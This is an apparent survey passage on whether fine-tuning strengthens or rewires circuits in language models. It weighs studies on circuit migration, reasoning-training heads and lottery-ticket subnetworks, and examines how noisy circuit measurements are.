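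If training has to rework certain layers, extra trainable parameters should help most there. Wang and colleagues tested this with their CircuitLoRA method. They fine-tuned the model once, compared the circuits before and after, and picked the five layers where edge scores had changed most. They then trained the original model again with LoRA, using rank 32 in those five layers and rank 8 in the others.

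Across nine tests, CircuitLoRA beat ordinary LoRA at rank 16 by about 2.5 points on average (reported as 2.46%), with fewer trainable parameters. The largest gain was on number sequences, where it reached 92.2%, compared with 83.4% for ordinary LoRA and 81.7% when five random layers got the higher rank. On multiplication and division, it beat each alternative by only half a point.

The comparison with random layers suggests that the chosen layers matter for learning these tasks. It is weaker evidence for rewiring, because an edge's score also changes when training strengthens the edge, so the method would select layers with strengthened circuits too. On most tasks the chosen layers also had a higher learning rate, and the paper doesn't say whether the random layers did. The method also needs the circuit from a finished training run, so it can't predict where the changes will be.

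Wang and colleagues came closer to predicting a circuit in an experiment with two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45, of which the base model solved only 0.9%. They merged the circuit for addition and subtraction with the one for multiplication and division, then compared the result with the circuit for two-step problems. Of the 100 strongest edges, 69 were the same. The two simpler circuits shared 51, so much of the overlap may be common to arithmetic in general.

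They then used the merged circuit to choose the five layers for training on two-step problems. Accuracy reached 65.5%, compared with 67.2% when they chose the layers from the two-step circuit itself and 62.3% with random layers. The advantage over random layers is small, but the merged circuit let the researchers choose layers without first training on the two-step task. If the result holds up, the model learned a task it could hardly do before partly by combining circuits for simpler tasks, and the new circuit would consist largely of parts from those circuits.

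### Circuits that move during training

Some developers already use "locate-then-update" training, which relies on circuits staying in place. They find the parts of a model responsible for a task and train only those, hoping to preserve its other abilities. In *Navigating by Old Maps*, Chen and colleagues object that the important parts may change during training, so a circuit found beforehand could soon be out of date.

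They trained all the weights of Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B on one target task at a time, alongside OpenBookQA, a set of science questions that stood in for the abilities the models should keep. Each node in their circuits was a single weight matrix, such as the query matrix of one head. They tracked these circuits with Circuit Distance, which measures how much the edges' effects change, and Circuit Stability, which measures how consistent the circuit is across samples of the data. They take a large distance with high stability to mean that the model has moved a well-learned task to other parts, and a small distance with low stability to mean that it is still refining the parts it started with.

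They also compared tasks by how well Mistral-7B did them before training. Each row of the table shows the average distance for three tasks, in the paper's units.

| Tasks | Attention | MLP |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy below 40% before training | 1.64 | 0.92 |
| Accuracy above 70% before training | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| The same three tasks, using only questions the model already got right | 0.97 | 0.82 |

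Attention circuits changed about 40% less on the tasks the model was good at. This supports the objection that easy tasks make fine-tuning seem to change circuits less than it does. But the circuits still changed even when the model already answered every question correctly, so some of the change doesn't come from learning the task.

On those questions, accuracy fell by 3 to 7 points during training. Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits migrate even when the model has mastered the task, but some of the movement may be damage or random drift. A distance calculated from two samples at the same checkpoint would show how much of the measured movement is noise. The distance also rises if training strengthens an unchanged circuit.

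Attention parts moved more than MLP parts on most tasks. Chen and colleagues connect this to earlier work that links attention to skills, such as continuing a repeated pattern, and MLP layers to factual knowledge. When they trained Mistral-7B on two skills and two sets of facts, the attention distance was about 1.6 for the skills and 1.2 for the facts, and the MLP distance was about 0.8 for the skills and 0.4 for the facts.

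The gap between attention and MLP parts may partly reflect how many of each there are. Circuit Distance adds up changes over all edges, and Mistral-7B has only 64 MLP matrices among roughly 4,000 in the graph. Unless the researchers corrected for this, attention would tend to have the larger total even if individual edges changed equally. MLP circuits were also more stable across samples, which supports their conclusion without depending on that sum. The one exception to the overall pattern was the task of choosing the right pronoun for a name, where the MLP parts changed slightly more than the attention parts.

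### Training only the old circuit

Chen and colleagues then tested locate-then-update training. They found Mistral-7B's circuit for each target task and trained only the 800 matrices in that circuit, freezing everything else. For comparison, they trained 800 randomly chosen matrices with the same split between attention and MLP.

On arithmetic, training only the circuit and training only the random selection both worked better than training the whole model, but the circuit did no better than the random selection. Freezing most of the model seems to have helped, whichever parts were left to train. The circuit had an advantage only when it had grown to between 3,000 and 3,500 matrices, nearly 80% of the total, and the advantage was a few points at most.

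If fine-tuning taught arithmetic mainly by strengthening the existing circuit, training that circuit should work better than training random parts. The result counts against this, but it doesn't show that the model built a new circuit. Random matrices elsewhere in the network could learn to send better signals to the existing circuit, as the switching view would predict. It is also unclear how much the model learned. The paper says that accuracy on arithmetic never exceeded its level before training, but one of its tables shows a gain of 33 points when all the weights were trainable.

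Other researchers have reported clear benefits from locate-then-update training, especially for making models forget facts. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the stability of MLP circuits, which would keep a map of the circuit made before training accurate for longer. They tested this by training Mistral-7B to forget hazardous biology and to stop continuing repeated patterns. After training, the model got 73.6% of the biology questions wrong when only the circuit was trainable and 71.6% when only random parts were. For repeated patterns, the figures were 95.5% and 95.2%. Training only the circuit helped more with biology, as the explanation predicts, but a two-point advantage is weak evidence for it.

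The researchers also repeated the arithmetic training with a circuit found after an ordinary training run. This circuit guided training better than the old one and improved accuracy on both arithmetic and the science questions. If training had left the circuit much as it was, the two should have worked about equally well. Like CircuitLoRA, though, this approach requires training the model once to find out which parts to train.

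Chen and colleagues suggest that gradients might allow a real forecast, because they show which way training will push the weights. On arithmetic, circuits chosen with EAP changed less during training than those chosen with edge pruning (1.27 compared with 1.55). But accuracy was almost the same, at 73% and 74%, so the smaller change did not make the EAP circuits more useful.

### When the training objective changes

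Most fine-tuning keeps the basic task of predicting the next token. Kong, Lee and Jo (2026), in *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models*, studied a larger change, in which further training turns an autoregressive model, which writes from left to right, into a masked diffusion model. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks where the answer should be and fills them in over several steps, using the text on both sides. This change should be more likely than most fine-tuning to make a model reorganise its circuits.

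They compared Qwen2.5-7B with Dream-7B, which was trained from it, and LLaMA-2-7B with DiffuLLaMA-7B. Two of the four tasks, the name puzzle and completing a sentence with a later year, depend mainly on earlier text. The other two depend on the whole answer or on text that follows. In Countdown, the model combines given numbers to reach a target, and in semantic infilling, it supplies a missing phrase in the middle of a sentence.

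For each pair and task, Kong and colleagues used 500 examples that both models got right. This avoids comparing a circuit for correct answers with one for mistakes, though it leaves out the examples on which the new model improved. They kept the 1,000 edges with the highest EAP-IG scores in each model. They also calculated a centre of gravity, which is the average layer number weighted by the importance $A_l$ of the parts in each layer $l$:

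$$\text{CoG} = \frac{\sum_l l \, A_l}{\sum_l A_l}$$

The table gives the approximate number of shared edges, converted from the paper's Jaccard scores, and the centre of gravity before and after diffusion training. A lower centre of gravity means that the important parts are closer to the input.

| Task | Qwen to Dream: shared edges | Centre of gravity | LLaMA to DiffuLLaMA: shared edges | Centre of gravity |
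|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name puzzle | 320 | 17.5 → 20.4 | 160 | 18.2 → 19.8 |
| Later year | 450 | 18.7 → 14.4 | 100 | 17.3 → 11.7 |
| Countdown | 16 | 16.5 → 4.8 | 62 | 17.1 → 5.3 |
| Infilling | 370 | 13.7 → 3.8 | 35 | 13.1 → 3.9 |

Kong and colleagues conclude that diffusion training keeps old circuits where they still suit the task and reorganises them where they don't. The circuits' centre of gravity supports this better than their edges do, because the Qwen pair shared more edges on infilling, where the circuits should have changed more, than on the name puzzle. The size of the shift in the centre on infilling is also uncertain. The main comparison for the Qwen pair used three diffusion steps and put Dream's centre at layer 3.8, but a separate check using either two or four steps put it at about 10.6.

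Ablations support both parts of the conclusion. When the researchers removed the edges that the two models shared on the name puzzle, accuracy fell to 28%, but it stayed at 92% when they removed the same number of other edges. The inherited edges were therefore important, though they were a minority.

In Countdown, ablating important parts in layers 2 to 8 of the diffusion model cut accuracy from 91% to 35%, while control ablations left it at 89%. This shows that the diffusion model depends on these early parts. Showing that diffusion training made them more important would require ablating the same parts in the original model.

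The near-total change of edges in Countdown is the most striking evidence for rewiring at this scale, but it may not apply to ordinary fine-tuning. The training data, the objective and the way the model produces answers changed together. Diffusion models also let each token attend to later ones, which gives early layers access to information they previously lacked. Kong and colleagues therefore don't attribute the shift to the objective alone.

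### How RL and SFT differ in one model

The type of fine-tuning may also affect how much of a circuit survives. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*, Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on science questions with SFT and with a variant of GRPO. They used learned masks to find the attention heads that carry the information needed for chemistry questions.

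The starting model's circuit had 297 heads, just over half of the model's 576. The SFT model's circuit had about 265 heads and included 52% of the original circuit's heads, while the RL model's had about 296 and included 68%. In a plot of the runs that scored high on the science questions, the overlap is higher, at 59% for SFT and 72.5% for RL, but the gap is similar.

These circuits are so large that they would overlap substantially by chance. A random set of 265 heads would include 46% of the original circuit, and a random set of 296 would include 51%. The SFT figure of 52% is therefore only slightly above chance. This could mean that SFT replaced most of the circuit, or that the masks are unreliable and would select different heads if the researchers ran the search twice on the same model. Rojas Nunez and colleagues don't report repeating the search.

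It is also unclear which model RL training started from. According to the method description, it started from the SFT model. If so, RL couldn't have preserved the heads that SFT had dropped from the circuit, so it must have brought some of them back. But in the plot of the training runs, both runs start with the whole original circuit.

The RL model kept more of its earlier abilities than the SFT model did, although its predictions had moved further from the starting model's. It also learned the science questions more slowly. At low scores on the new task, the two methods preserved similar shares of the circuit, and the difference grew as scores rose. Part of the apparent difference between RL and SFT may therefore depend on how much the model has learned.

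The researchers also checked whether training changed the most important heads more than others, and found that neither SFT nor RL did. The correlation between a head's importance in the original circuit and the change in its mask value was −0.125 for SFT and 0.022 for RL. These results don't fit well with the simple view that training mainly strengthens the heads that already matter most.

### Heads that appear during reasoning training

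Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, which base models rarely do, so they are an obvious place to look for new circuits. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked for "emergent heads", their term for attention heads that join a model's circuit during reasoning training.

They first compared Qwen models with versions that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its reasoning model R1, a form of SFT called distillation. The distilled models' circuits kept about two thirds of the original heads and all the MLP layers, and added many other heads. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B themselves and searched for its circuit every 100 steps. With SFT, about half of the new heads had joined by step 100, and most stayed to the end. With GRPO, a few heads came and went as the reward rose and fell, and only a small set remained. Park and colleagues conclude that SFT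 builds new reasoning pathways, while GRPO mostly makes better use of old ones.

To test whether the heads matter, they zeroed the output of 5 to 10 heads at a time in the distilled models. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly on three mathematics competitions and GPQA, a set of hard science questions. "Old heads" are heads that were in only the original model's circuit.

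| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, intact | 30.0 | 26.6 | 18.6 | 66.2 |
| 1.5B, without emergent heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 17.1 | 59.0 |
| 1.5B, without old heads | 30.0 | 23.3 | 12.1 | 53.0 |
| 7B, intact | 40.0 | 43.3 | 35.3 | 81.9 |
| 7B, without emergent heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 35.8 | 78.3 |
| 7B, without old heads | 53.3 | 43.3 | 37.3 | 83.1 |

In the smaller model, removing the emergent heads lowered every score. But removing the old heads, which the tuned model should no longer need, did more damage on GPQA and AMC. In the larger model, the AIME 2024 score rose when the researchers removed the emergent heads. AIME has only 30 questions a year, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0% to 26.6% is one question and the larger model's rise from 40.0% to 53.3% is four.

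In the model that Park and colleagues trained with SFT, removing about ten emergent heads had a much larger effect and often reduced scores to nearly zero. This effect may not be specific to reasoning. Removing the heads in a circuit for trivia questions also reduced every score in the small distilled model to zero, so some heads may be necessary for producing any sensible answer.

They also used different prompts for each model when finding the heads. For the original model, the clean prompt contained an answer in that model's style and the corrupted prompt contained one in the reasoning model's style. For the reasoning model, they swapped the two. Differences between the circuits could therefore come from the text as well as the weights. A head that responds to "Okay, so I have this problem" could look new even if it responded to the same words in the original model. Running both models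 on the same clean and corrupted prompts would separate the two explanations.

### An old representation with a new use

Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, did run both models on the same text. Their paper appeared two months before *Thinking Sparks!* and bears on the same question. It is about backtracking, in which a reasoning model stops, often with the word "Wait", and tries another approach.

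The researchers had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B write solutions to 300 problems and marked where it backtracked. They gave this text to its base model, Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded the activations in layer 10, about 8 to 13 tokens before each backtrack. They then subtracted the average activation over all comparable positions in the text to get a steering vector, a direction they could add to a model's activations while it wrote.

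Adding this vector to the reasoning model made it backtrack much more often. The vector worked about as well as one from the reasoning model's own activations, and the two had a cosine similarity of 0.74. Several other vectors had a much smaller effect, although random noise also produced some extra backtracking. The vector didn't directly raise the logit of "wait", so it seems to represent something that later layers turn into backtracking.

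Neither vector made the base model backtrack. The direction existed before reasoning training, but only the reasoning model used it to backtrack. Ward and colleagues call this repurposing, in which training uses an old representation to form new circuits. This counts as rewiring rather than strengthening because the connection between the direction and backtracking is new.

The direction is only part of the mechanism, since it was active in many places where the model didn't backtrack and absent in some where it did. The experiment covers only one pair of models and doesn't identify which later parts changed. The failure in the base model might also depend on context, because eight turns of unrelated dialogue made a Llama base model follow hints. Steering the base model partway through a solution that already contains some backtracking would show whether it lacks the connection or only needs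 the right prompt to use it.

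## When do two measured circuits count as the same?

Ward and colleagues found nearly the same direction in the model before and after reasoning training, but it triggered backtracking only in the trained model. Whether this counts as the same circuit depends on whether one compares the direction itself or its effect on behavior. Much of the dispute over whether fine-tuning strengthens or rewires circuits comes from comparing them at different levels, and with methods whose results vary even when the model hasn't changed.

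### Nodes, edges, functions and algorithms

Two circuits can match in their nodes, their edges, the function each part performs, or the algorithm the parts carry out together. A match at one level doesn't guarantee a match at another.

Prakash and colleagues say that Llama-7B and Goat-7B solve the box puzzles with the same mechanism, because the four groups of heads still do the same jobs in the same order. Yet the two circuits share 54 of 193 heads (a Jaccard similarity of 0.28), counting a head as shared only if it stayed in its group. By this figure alone, fine-tuning would seem to have replaced most of the circuit in the best-known example of strengthening. When Chhabra and colleagues trained GPT-2 on wrong names, by contrast, the circuit kept largely the same heads, but several of them now did the opposite job.

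A circuit's components can also fluctuate during pretraining while its algorithm stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites Tigges and colleagues (2024), who found this in two circuits they followed through the pretraining of the Pythia models. If this is normal, new heads in a circuit after fine-tuning are weak evidence of a new algorithm. But the algorithm is the hardest level to measure, because automated searches only list nodes or edges, and a researcher then has to work out what each component does.

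### How much circuits vary without any training

*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2026) treats a circuit as an estimate from a sample of prompts and measures how uncertain that estimate is. It covers GPT-2 small and both the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B.

Some of the uncertainty comes from the model itself, because an edge's effect varies between prompts. When every edge of GPT-2 small was patched exactly, one prompt at a time, the standard deviation of an edge's effect was often about half its average. With edge attribution patching (EAP), the standard deviation was often larger than the average, so a score averaged over a modest dataset can be far off.

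They then varied several settings of the search at once, including the sample of prompts, the replacement values and the way of averaging scores. The task was to complete a sentence with a later year. Across 330 circuits, only 464 of GPT-2's 32,491 edges ever appeared, so the searches repeatedly found the same small part of the network. The circuits overlapped much less within that part. Half of the 464 edges appeared in at least 10% of the circuits, and 94 appeared in at least 30%. The paper counts seven that appeared in more than 80%, but its list of the most frequent edges has only four above that level. These figures don't show how much each setting contributed to the differences between circuits.

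To isolate the effect of the sample, Méloux and colleagues resampled the original prompts with replacement to make 100 new datasets and repeated the search on each. The table shows the average Jaccard similarity between the resulting circuits. The paper lists no figure for GPT-2 on the year task.

| Task | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B | Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name puzzle | 0.67 | 0.39 | 0.34 |
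| Later year | – | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.69 |

They tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable, and only one of these eight results reaches it. Within either Llama model, the circuits measured on two samples of name-puzzle prompts have a similarity of about 0.35. If a study compared the two models on that task and also found 0.35, the result would not show that instruction tuning had rebuilt the circuit.

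The problem is probably less severe in most fine-tuning studies. The circuits listed for the tuned Llama model have only 3 to 33 edges, so one or two borderline edges change the overlap a lot. Wang, Hu and colleagues kept 5% of the edges in Pythia-1.4B, which would be about 4,000 edges in the graph that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* uses for that model. Many of the Llama circuits were also poor, and on the name puzzle they disagreed with the full model's top answer about two thirds of the time. A study that uses the same prompts at every checkpoint also avoids some of the noise, because any peculiarity of the sample affects every search.

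The choice of method can affect the measured circuit even more than the sample does. For the year task in the tuned Llama model, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 28 and 10 edges that shared only three edges. The circuits' predictions differed from the full model's in 19% and 20% of cases.

### Different circuits that do the same thing

If two circuits perform equally well, the differences between their edges may not matter. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests this with a copying task. The prompt lists random words and then repeats the start of the list, and the model has to supply the next word on the list. The researchers ran ACDC on five Pythia models and changed only how common the words were in the pretraining data. They repeated each search three times with new prompts.

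In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.39 when they were found with equally common words, and 0.37 when the words came from different frequency bands. This difference is statistically reliable but tiny compared with the disagreement between repeated searches.

The circuits nevertheless worked on each other's prompts. When the researchers ran a circuit on another sample of the same kind, its accuracy was 99% to 102% of its usual level. They also added the edges that ACDC had selected for only one frequency band to the edges common to all conditions. This helped 81% to 97% as much on the other bands as on the band the edges were selected for, depending on the model. They conclude that the search returns one of many interchangeable circuits.

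A control experiment suggests that these tests can detect a real difference. The researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where one cue calls for copying from the prompt and another for recalling a memorised pair. In six of these models, ablations confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and recall on MLP layers. The circuits for the two rules had a similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for circuits from repeated searches on the same rule. Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other.

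But measured circuits may not usually be interchangeable. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varies seven choices in the analysis and reports circuits that are not functionally interchangeable, so researchers have to test each case. The copying task may be an easy case, because all but the smallest Pythia model did it almost perfectly, while fine-tuning studies often start with a model that does badly at its task.

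### How a cutoff exaggerates small changes

A search scores every edge, and a cutoff determines which edges are in the circuit. With a cutoff of 0.100, an edge whose score rises from 0.099 to 0.101 counts as added, while one whose score falls from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as unchanged, although it has lost half its effect. If the circuit has a fixed size, such as the top 5% of edges, each edge that enters replaces another, even if the other edge's score hasn't changed.

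Suppose a graph has 80,000 edges and the circuit keeps 4,000. If 1,000 of those score just above the cutoff and another 1,000 edges score just below it, small changes in score might move half of each group across the cutoff. A comparison would then show 500 edges deleted and 500 added. The two circuits would share 87.5% of their edges and have a Jaccard similarity of 0.78.

The copying experiment fits this pattern. When the researchers ranked the edges with EAP-IG instead of ACDC, between 59% and 84% of the edges found in only one condition ranked too low to be included in a circuit of the same size. The edges found in all conditions ranked much higher.

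A circuit's edges can also change more than its nodes. Pythia-1.4B has 384 attention heads and 24 MLP layers but about 80,000 edges in the graph above, roughly 200 per node. A node drops out of a circuit only when all its edges do. If each edge had a 30% chance of dropping out independently, a node with two edges in the circuit would drop out 9% of the time, and one with five edges only 0.2% of the time.

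In the arithmetic experiments, edges changed more than nodes. This supports the claim that fine-tuning rewires the circuit only if the gap between edge and node changes is wider than the gap that repeated searches at a single checkpoint produce.

### Parts that many tasks share

The same model doing the same task can also look very consistent or hardly consistent at all, depending on the size of the nodes. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five models. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they picked the 10% of nodes with the highest scores, and they defined the task's circuit as the nodes picked for at least half of the prompts. With EAP-IG, a typical prompt shared 89% of its nodes with the task circuit when the nodes were attention heads and whole MLP layers, but only 4% when they were single MLP neurons.

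The circuits made of heads and layers weren't specific to their tasks, though. Ablating a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit, compared with 29 points more for circuits made of neurons. The learned features of one Gemma model behaved much like neurons, so using features instead doesn't solve the problem.

The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. Circuits of heads and layers for two different tasks had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56. For a single task, the circuits found by two methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, had a similarity of only 0.23.

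The circuits of a base model and its tuned version could overlap heavily because both include parts that almost any task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP layers. Li and Subramani suggest that these layers do general work, such as storing knowledge. An overlap figure is more informative alongside a comparison with a different task, such as the memory test that Gupta and Gupta used as a comparison for context grounding.

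### Base and tuned models compared with a baseline

Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026) make this kind of comparison for instruction tuning in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*. Anchoring is the tendency of an irrelevant number to pull a judgement towards it. They took 100 questions with numerical answers, offered nine options for each, and put a sentence about a slot machine before the question, containing a low number, a high number or a row of Xs. They used EAP-IG to find the edges that carried the number's influence in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and kept the top 5%.

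The base and tuned versions shared 64% to 66% of these edges, but the circuits for low and high numbers within one model also shared only 66% to 71%. Instruction tuning therefore changed the edges slightly more than switching from a low number to a high one did. The overlap between versions is not enough on its own to conclude that tuning replaced a third of the circuit.

The choice of measure also affects how such a result sounds. If two circuits of $n$ edges share a fraction $f$, they have $fn$ edges in common and $2n - fn$ distinct edges between them, so

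$$J = \frac{fn}{2n - fn} = \frac{f}{2 - f}$$

If two circuits of equal size share 65% of their edges, their Jaccard similarity is 0.48. Researchers could therefore describe the same two circuits as mostly shared or as half changed, depending on which measure they use. Two random sets, each containing 5% of the model's edges, would share about 5% of their edges and have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.03.

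Owusu and colleagues also tested whether the circuits could replace each other. They ran each model on the prompt with Xs, left the circuit's edges unchanged, and set all other edges to their values from the prompt with the number. A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit preserves all of the model's resistance to the number, and 0 means it preserves none.

| Number and model | Own circuit | Circuit for the other number | Circuit from the other version of the model |
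|---|---|---|---|
| Low, Qwen base | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.29 |
| Low, Qwen tuned | 0.89 | 1.74 | 1.86 |
| Low, Llama base | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.41 |
| Low, Llama tuned | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| High, Qwen base | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.10 |
| High, Qwen tuned | 1.07 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| High, Llama base | 0.86 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| High, Llama tuned | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.57 |

Random sets of edges scored about zero. The overlap between the base and tuned circuits was almost the same in every row, but swapping them gave values from 0.17 to 1.86, which is a large overshoot.

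For low numbers, three of the four models did clearly worse with the other version's circuit than with their own, which suggests that tuning changed which edges mattered most. For high numbers, swapping circuits usually worked well. But the lists of edges are imprecise, since the tuned Llama model did twice as well on low numbers with the circuit for high numbers as with the one for low numbers. When Owusu and colleagues averaged over circuit sizes up to the whole graph, the swapped circuits scored between 0.90 and 0.99, and random ones scored no more than 0.33. The two versions of each model therefore seem to share a broad pathway and differ mainly in its few strongest edges.

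The comparison between low and high numbers is also an imperfect baseline. A model may process the two differently, which would reduce the overlap more than noise alone. Comparing two samples of questions with the same kind of number would measure the noise directly.

### More than one circuit can be right

Larger samples and better scores would reduce the noise, but they might still not lead to a single circuit. An explanation is non-identifiable if several explanations fit the evidence equally well, however much data there is. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) tested for this in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough to check every possible explanation. Several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, a single circuit could have several interpretations, and several algorithms could match the network's internal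 activity. If the same is true of larger models, we would expect their circuits to be unstable, but the instability doesn't prove it, because some of it may come from small samples and rough estimates.

An example in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how this can happen. An input $X$ is either 0 or 1. Two nodes, $A$ and $B$, each copy it, and the output is

$$Y = A \lor B$$

which is 1 if either node is 1. With $B$ set to 0, $A$ alone reproduces the model's behaviour perfectly, and $B$ does so equally well with $A$ set to 0. A preference for small circuits rules out keeping both nodes but can't decide between them.

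Suppose that both models contain both nodes, but a search finds only $A$ in the base model and only $B$ in the tuned one. The measured overlap is zero, which wrongly suggests that fine-tuning replaced the whole circuit. A researcher could detect the mistake by setting $B$ to 1 when the input is 0. The real model then outputs 1, while a circuit consisting only of $A$ predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts the result of every such test.

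*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) argues that the problem is general in large models. These models have so many possible sets of edges that some sets with little overlap must add up to almost the same output. If the model's answer scores far enough above the alternatives, the small remaining differences don't change it. The paper presents this argument as a proof that such circuits exist. That is a reason not to use faithfulness as the only test, but it doesn't show that the model relies on each of these circuits in normal use.

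Fine-tuning may also change how many alternative circuits a model has. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) reports that alternative circuits are common when a model is unsure of its answer and less common when it is confident. Training on a task usually makes the model more confident, so repeated searches might find more similar circuits after training for that reason alone. In Wang, Hu and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, fewer parts entered or left the circuit as accuracy improved. Their models may have been settling on a new circuit, or they may have had fewer alternatives for the search to find.

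### Testing a fixed circuit in both models

Running the base model's circuit in the tuned model avoids part of this problem, because the circuit doesn't have to be unique. In the example above, if $A$ alone still produces the right output after fine-tuning, fine-tuning has preserved that route, whether or not $B$ also works. There is no second search that could introduce a false difference. If the circuit fails in the tuned model, the result is still ambiguous, because the original list may have been poor, as some were in the anchoring experiment.

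The result also depends on how strictly researchers test the circuit. A strict test keeps only the selected edges, while a more permissive one keeps everything the selected nodes send out. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, the edges common to all conditions in Pythia-1.4B reached about 12% accuracy under the strict test and 85 points more under the permissive one. Prakash and colleagues kept whole heads when they ran Llama-7B's circuit in the tuned models, which is closer to the permissive test. Their result shows that the old heads can do most of the task, but not that they do it through the old connections. Fine-tuning could preserve the heads and still change many of the edges between them, so evidence of preserved heads and changed edges doesn't necessarily conflict.

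### Controls for a convincing study

The most important control is to measure how much circuits vary within each model. A researcher can repeat the search on several samples of prompts and calculate the average similarity between circuits from the base model ($J_{BB}$), between circuits from the tuned model ($J_{TT}$), and between circuits from different models ($J_{BT}$). The change that sampling noise doesn't explain is then roughly

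$$\frac{J_{BB} + J_{TT}}{2} - J_{BT}$$

A $J_{BT}$ of 0.48 indicates almost no effect of training if the other two values are 0.50, but a large change in the circuit if they are 0.85. Méloux and colleagues recommend at least 100 samples. This is practical with gradient methods but much less so with ACDC, which took about 736 GPU-hours in the copying study, with only three samples per condition and models of at most 1.4 billion parameters.

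Other controls address the remaining explanations:

- **The same prompts.** Both models should receive the same text, with a separate comparison for questions that both answer correctly.
- **Several cutoffs and methods.** A change that appears with only one cutoff or one way of scoring edges may come from the search. Publishing the scores would let readers distinguish a strong edge that disappeared from a borderline one.
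- **Unrelated and random circuits.** A circuit for another task shows how much overlap to expect from shared parts. Random circuits should have the same size and the same mix of heads and MLP layers.
- **Transfer in both directions.** The base model's circuit should run in the tuned model and the tuned model's in the base model, with only the selected edges kept.
- **A test of the gain.** Giving the circuit's parts their base-model outputs inside the tuned model shows whether the improvement depends on them.
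- **Known cases.** The tests should detect a difference between models that are known to use different mechanisms. They should also be run on a base model that has had some extra training on its original pretraining data, to show how far circuits drift when training teaches the model nothing new.

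## Do the changed weights form a subnetwork that was already there?

Comparing weights avoids the noise of a circuit search, because subtracting one checkpoint from another shows exactly which weights differ. Some researchers have used such comparisons to argue that training selects from what a network already contains. If a network can learn a task just by choosing among its existing weights, learning doesn't require building anything new. And if fine-tuning changes much the same small set of weights every time, those weights look like a subnetwork that was already in the model. There is evidence for both points, but much less evidence that these weights correspond to circuits.

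### Lottery tickets

Frankle and Carbin found their subnetworks in small image classifiers. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give the network random weights $\theta_0$ and keep a copy of them.
2. Train the network.
3. Prune it by removing the weights that ended closest to zero. This gives a mask $m$, with a one for each weight that stays and a zero for each weight that goes.
4. Rewind the remaining weights to their values in $\theta_0$ and train again.

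The second round of training therefore starts from the network $f(x;\, m \odot \theta_0)$, where $\odot$ multiplies each weight by its entry in the mask. Frankle and Carbin repeated these steps, pruning a little each time. The resulting subnetworks had less than 10% to 20% of the full network's weights but learned as well as it did. They did worse when given new random starting weights, so both the starting values and the pattern of connections mattered.

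The original procedure did not work in larger image networks, so Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, had to rewind the weights to a point slightly after the start of training. In those networks, early training had helped make the winning subnetwork. Chen, Frankle and colleagues (2020), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks*, then rewound a fine-tuned language model to its pretrained weights. Depending on the task, they could remove 40% to 90% of those weights and still fine-tune the rest to full accuracy.

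These subnetworks all still need training, so they show only that many weights are dispensable.

### Masks over random weights

A stronger version of the hypothesis drops the second round of training. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) used a mask, which they call a supermask, to remove some weights from an untrained network, and left the rest at their random values. The masked network correctly classified about 80% of handwritten digits and 24% of small photographs, where guessing would give 10% on either task. Replacing each remaining weight with a constant of the same sign raised these figures to 86% and 41%. The mask kept weights that had grown large in training without changing sign, so it contained information about the task that the random weights lacked.

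In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2020) learned the mask directly. They gave each weight a score, kept the highest-scoring weights, and used gradient descent to adjust the scores but not the weights. The subnetwork they found in a large random network matched the accuracy of a smaller, fully trained network on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

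Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2020) proved in *Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* that for any target network with bounded weights, a random network twice as deep and wide enough almost certainly contains a subnetwork that computes nearly the same function.

The idea is to imitate the target one connection at a time. Suppose the target has a connection of strength 0.5. The random network has extra width, so it has many paths between the same two points, each through its own extra unit. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the strength of each path be a random number between −1 and 1. Each path then has a 1% chance of being within 0.01 of the target strength. With 500 paths, the chance that none of them is that close is $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.7%. The mask keeps a path that fits and removes the others.

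Pensia, Rajput and colleagues (2020) showed in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* that far fewer paths are enough if the mask can keep several whose strengths add up. Twenty paths can be combined in more than a million ways.

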